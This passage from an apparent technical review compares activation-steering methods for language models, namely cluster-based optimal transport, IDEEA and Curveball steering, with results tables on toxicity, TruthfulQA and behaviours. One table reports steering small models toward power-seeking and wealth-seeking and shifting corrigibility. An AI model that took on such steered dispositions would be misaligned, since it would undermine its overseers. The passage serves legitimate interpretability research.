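Sharp routing also needs a small ε. When Makarov restored the larger default ε and left everything else unchanged, the text at strength 3 became repeated fragments. A large ε moves every toxic cluster towards nearly the same point, the mean of the non-toxic activations. Sharp routing then removes whatever made a token's cluster distinctive, which may include information about the word itself. Makarov offers a similar explanation but did not test it.

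### How much a single vector achieves

One of the controls used the same 32 clusters and the same plan, but set σ = 10 and used routing weights that ignored cluster size. Every token then received nearly the same displacement, close to the unweighted average of the 32. This is almost a single global vector, but it differs from −δ because small clusters count as much as large ones.

At strength 2, the control left 22% less toxicity than the mean difference on Gemma and 14% less on Granite. At strength 3, it left 30% less on Gemma and 29% less on Granite. The sharper map did not leave significantly less toxicity than the control on Gemma at any strength. On Granite at strength 3, it left clearly less than the control, and the gap was 32% of the toxicity left by the mean difference.

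Part of the control's advantage comes from its length. Its component along −δ was 10% longer than δ on Gemma and 4% longer on Granite. Judging by how toxicity falls as the strength of the mean difference increases, the extra length would reduce toxicity by less than a fifth on Gemma and less than a tenth on Granite. The rest of the advantage presumably comes from the control's slightly different direction.

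Reweighting the clusters could explain that difference. The largest toxic clusters mostly contain function words such as "the" and "of", while profanity and slurs are concentrated in the clusters with the longest displacements. A mean difference over all tokens weights each cluster by its size, so common words dominate it. Weighting all clusters equally gives the small ones more influence. As with the rare subclass in the 90/10 example, changing the weights can improve a single direction without adding others.

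These clusters are also weak evidence on whether toxicity is multimodal in the sense of having separate modes for insults, threats and identity attacks, because they group tokens largely by their role in a sentence and Makarov did not check for gaps between them. The sharper map moved function words and punctuation 11% to 17% less far along −δ than the mean difference did, and words typical of toxic comments 1% to 6% further. Part of its benefit could therefore come from moving harmless words less, which requires only a single direction with a strength that varies between tokens.

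The sharper map and the control differ in bandwidth and in how they handle cluster size, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pushing different tokens differently. A cleaner control would add the sharper map's average push to every token. Makarov didn't run that control or try simpler ways of matching the clusters, so it's unknown how much optimal transport itself helps.

### IDEEA chooses one direction at a time

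*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that avoids mixing displacements. It works on the outputs of selected attention heads. For each head, it divides the positive and the negative activations into the same number of clusters, between two and six, and pairs each positive cluster with one negative cluster. It tries every pairing and keeps the one whose directions are most similar to each other on average.

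During generation, IDEEA selects one of these directions for each activation, using one of two rules. The nearest-cluster rule finds the cluster centre closest to the activation, in either class, and uses the direction for that centre's pair. The min-perp rule picks the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation, to preserve as much of the activation's original content as possible.

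The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by refusing to answer. Two of the baselines steer with mean differences. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) adds one at each selected head, and Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) adds one at a single layer. The table shows each method's score with its best settings on the whole test set.

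| Model | No steering | ITI | CAA | IDEEA, nearest cluster | IDEEA, min-perp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.780 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.747 | 0.823 | 0.815 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.805 | 0.841 | 0.833 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.711 | 0.722 | 0.747 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.795 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.299 | 0.529 | 0.572 |

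In a separate analysis, Wang and colleagues chose settings on four fifths of the test questions and scored them on the remaining fifth. The average improvement over no steering was 34% for min-perp and 28.5% for nearest cluster, compared with 16% for ITI and 11% for CAA. Gemma 2 2B strongly affects these averages because its unsteered score is so low that min-perp doubles it.

The advantage is smaller if we take the better of the two mean-difference scores for each model. Those scores average 0.720 in the table, compared with 0.744 for nearest cluster and 0.762 for min-perp.

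ITI is the closest control because it uses the same kind of intervention with one direction per head, but its tuning was coarse. Wang and colleagues tried nine combinations for ITI, from three strengths and three numbers of heads, and 45 for IDEEA, because they also varied the number of clusters. On Llama 2, the best ITI setting was worse than no steering, so even the lowest strength must have been too high. On three other models, ITI did best at the highest strength tried. A wider range of strengths would probably have narrowed the gap, although it might also have improved the nearest-cluster rule, which did best at the highest strength on four models.

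IDEEA's pairing raises the same problem as Makarov's control. Wang and colleagues state that the average of the paired directions equals the mean difference, but this is generally true only when the clusters within each class are the same size. Otherwise the average gives small clusters too much weight and differs from the mean difference. Adding this average to every activation would show how much of the improvement depends on choosing a direction for each input.

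In another comparison, each activation could combine its nearest positive centre with its nearest negative centre, without a fixed pairing. The score fell on all six models, by 0.033 on average, which suggests that too much freedom in choosing a direction is harmful. Fixed pairing keeps the directions similar to each other, so it may help partly by limiting noise, as partial pooling does.

The toxicity test used only Llama 3 8B and measured the share of safe responses to prompts designed to elicit toxic ones. Nearest cluster raised this share from 74% to 85%, compared with 79% for both ITI and min-perp and 77% for CAA. Adding one fixed direction from a sparse autoencoder raised it to 92%, so on this task, at least, a better single vector helped more than choosing among several directions.

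### Curveball steering follows a curved path

Curveball steering replaces clusters with a smooth curve. It uses kernel principal component analysis, which applies ordinary principal component analysis to products of coordinates as well as to the coordinates themselves. The method has three steps:

1. Project the training activations into this new space and find the direction from one class mean to the other.
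2. During generation, project the current activation and move it along that direction.
3. Reconstruct an activation from the new point, then add back whatever part of the original activation the projection had lost.

A straight line in the new space usually corresponds to a curve in activation space, so activations in different places move in different directions.

In the ±6 example, the classes have equal means on the important coordinate, but the mean of its square is 37 for the positives and 1 for the negatives. A degree-two kernel, whose products include this square, can therefore detect a difference even though δ is zero. Steering remains ambiguous because an activation near zero could increase its square by moving towards either +6 or −6, and the choice depends only on the reconstruction step.

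*Curveball Steering* compares the method with a mean difference scaled to length 1, using two small models. For behaviours, the table shows the largest increase in the probability of the matching multiple-choice answer, in percentage points. For traits, it shows the increase in a judge's score out of 100.

| Concept | Llama 3.2 1B, mean difference | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, mean difference | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball |
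|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |

Curveball did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons and worse in five. It had a clear advantage on multiple-choice behaviours but not on open-ended text, where the mean difference was far better at making Llama rude or humorous.

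In Phi, steering with the mean difference moved all four behaviours by less than three points, although it worked well for traits. The steering may have been too weak for behaviours. The two methods measure strength in different spaces, so equal strengths do not mean equal displacements. A search over layers and strengths like the one in GRACE, with fluency held equal, would better test whether the mean difference fails here.

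The evidence for clusters doesn't match the results well either. *Curveball Steering* uses corrigibility in Llama to illustrate the clusters. It divides the negative activations with k-means and computes a steering vector for each cluster, and these vectors differ from δ and from each other. But corrigibility is the only behaviour in Llama on which Curveball did worse than the mean difference.

Clustering one class can also produce different steering vectors when that class has no subclasses. Suppose the two activations in each pair have independent noise, and k-means splits a single Gaussian of negatives into two clusters. The cluster means are then about 1.6 standard deviations apart, while the positives paired with each cluster have the same mean. The two steering vectors therefore differ by that distance, even though every pair has the same true displacement.

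The length of the push predicted the results better. For the three behaviours on which Curveball beat the mean difference in Llama, activations further from their positive partners received longer pushes, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.54. For corrigibility the correlation was −0.42, and for the four traits it was between 0 and 0.14. The pattern is tentative with only eight concepts, but it suggests that part of the benefit comes from adjusting how far each activation moves. Scaling the mean difference separately for each activation could make the same adjustment.
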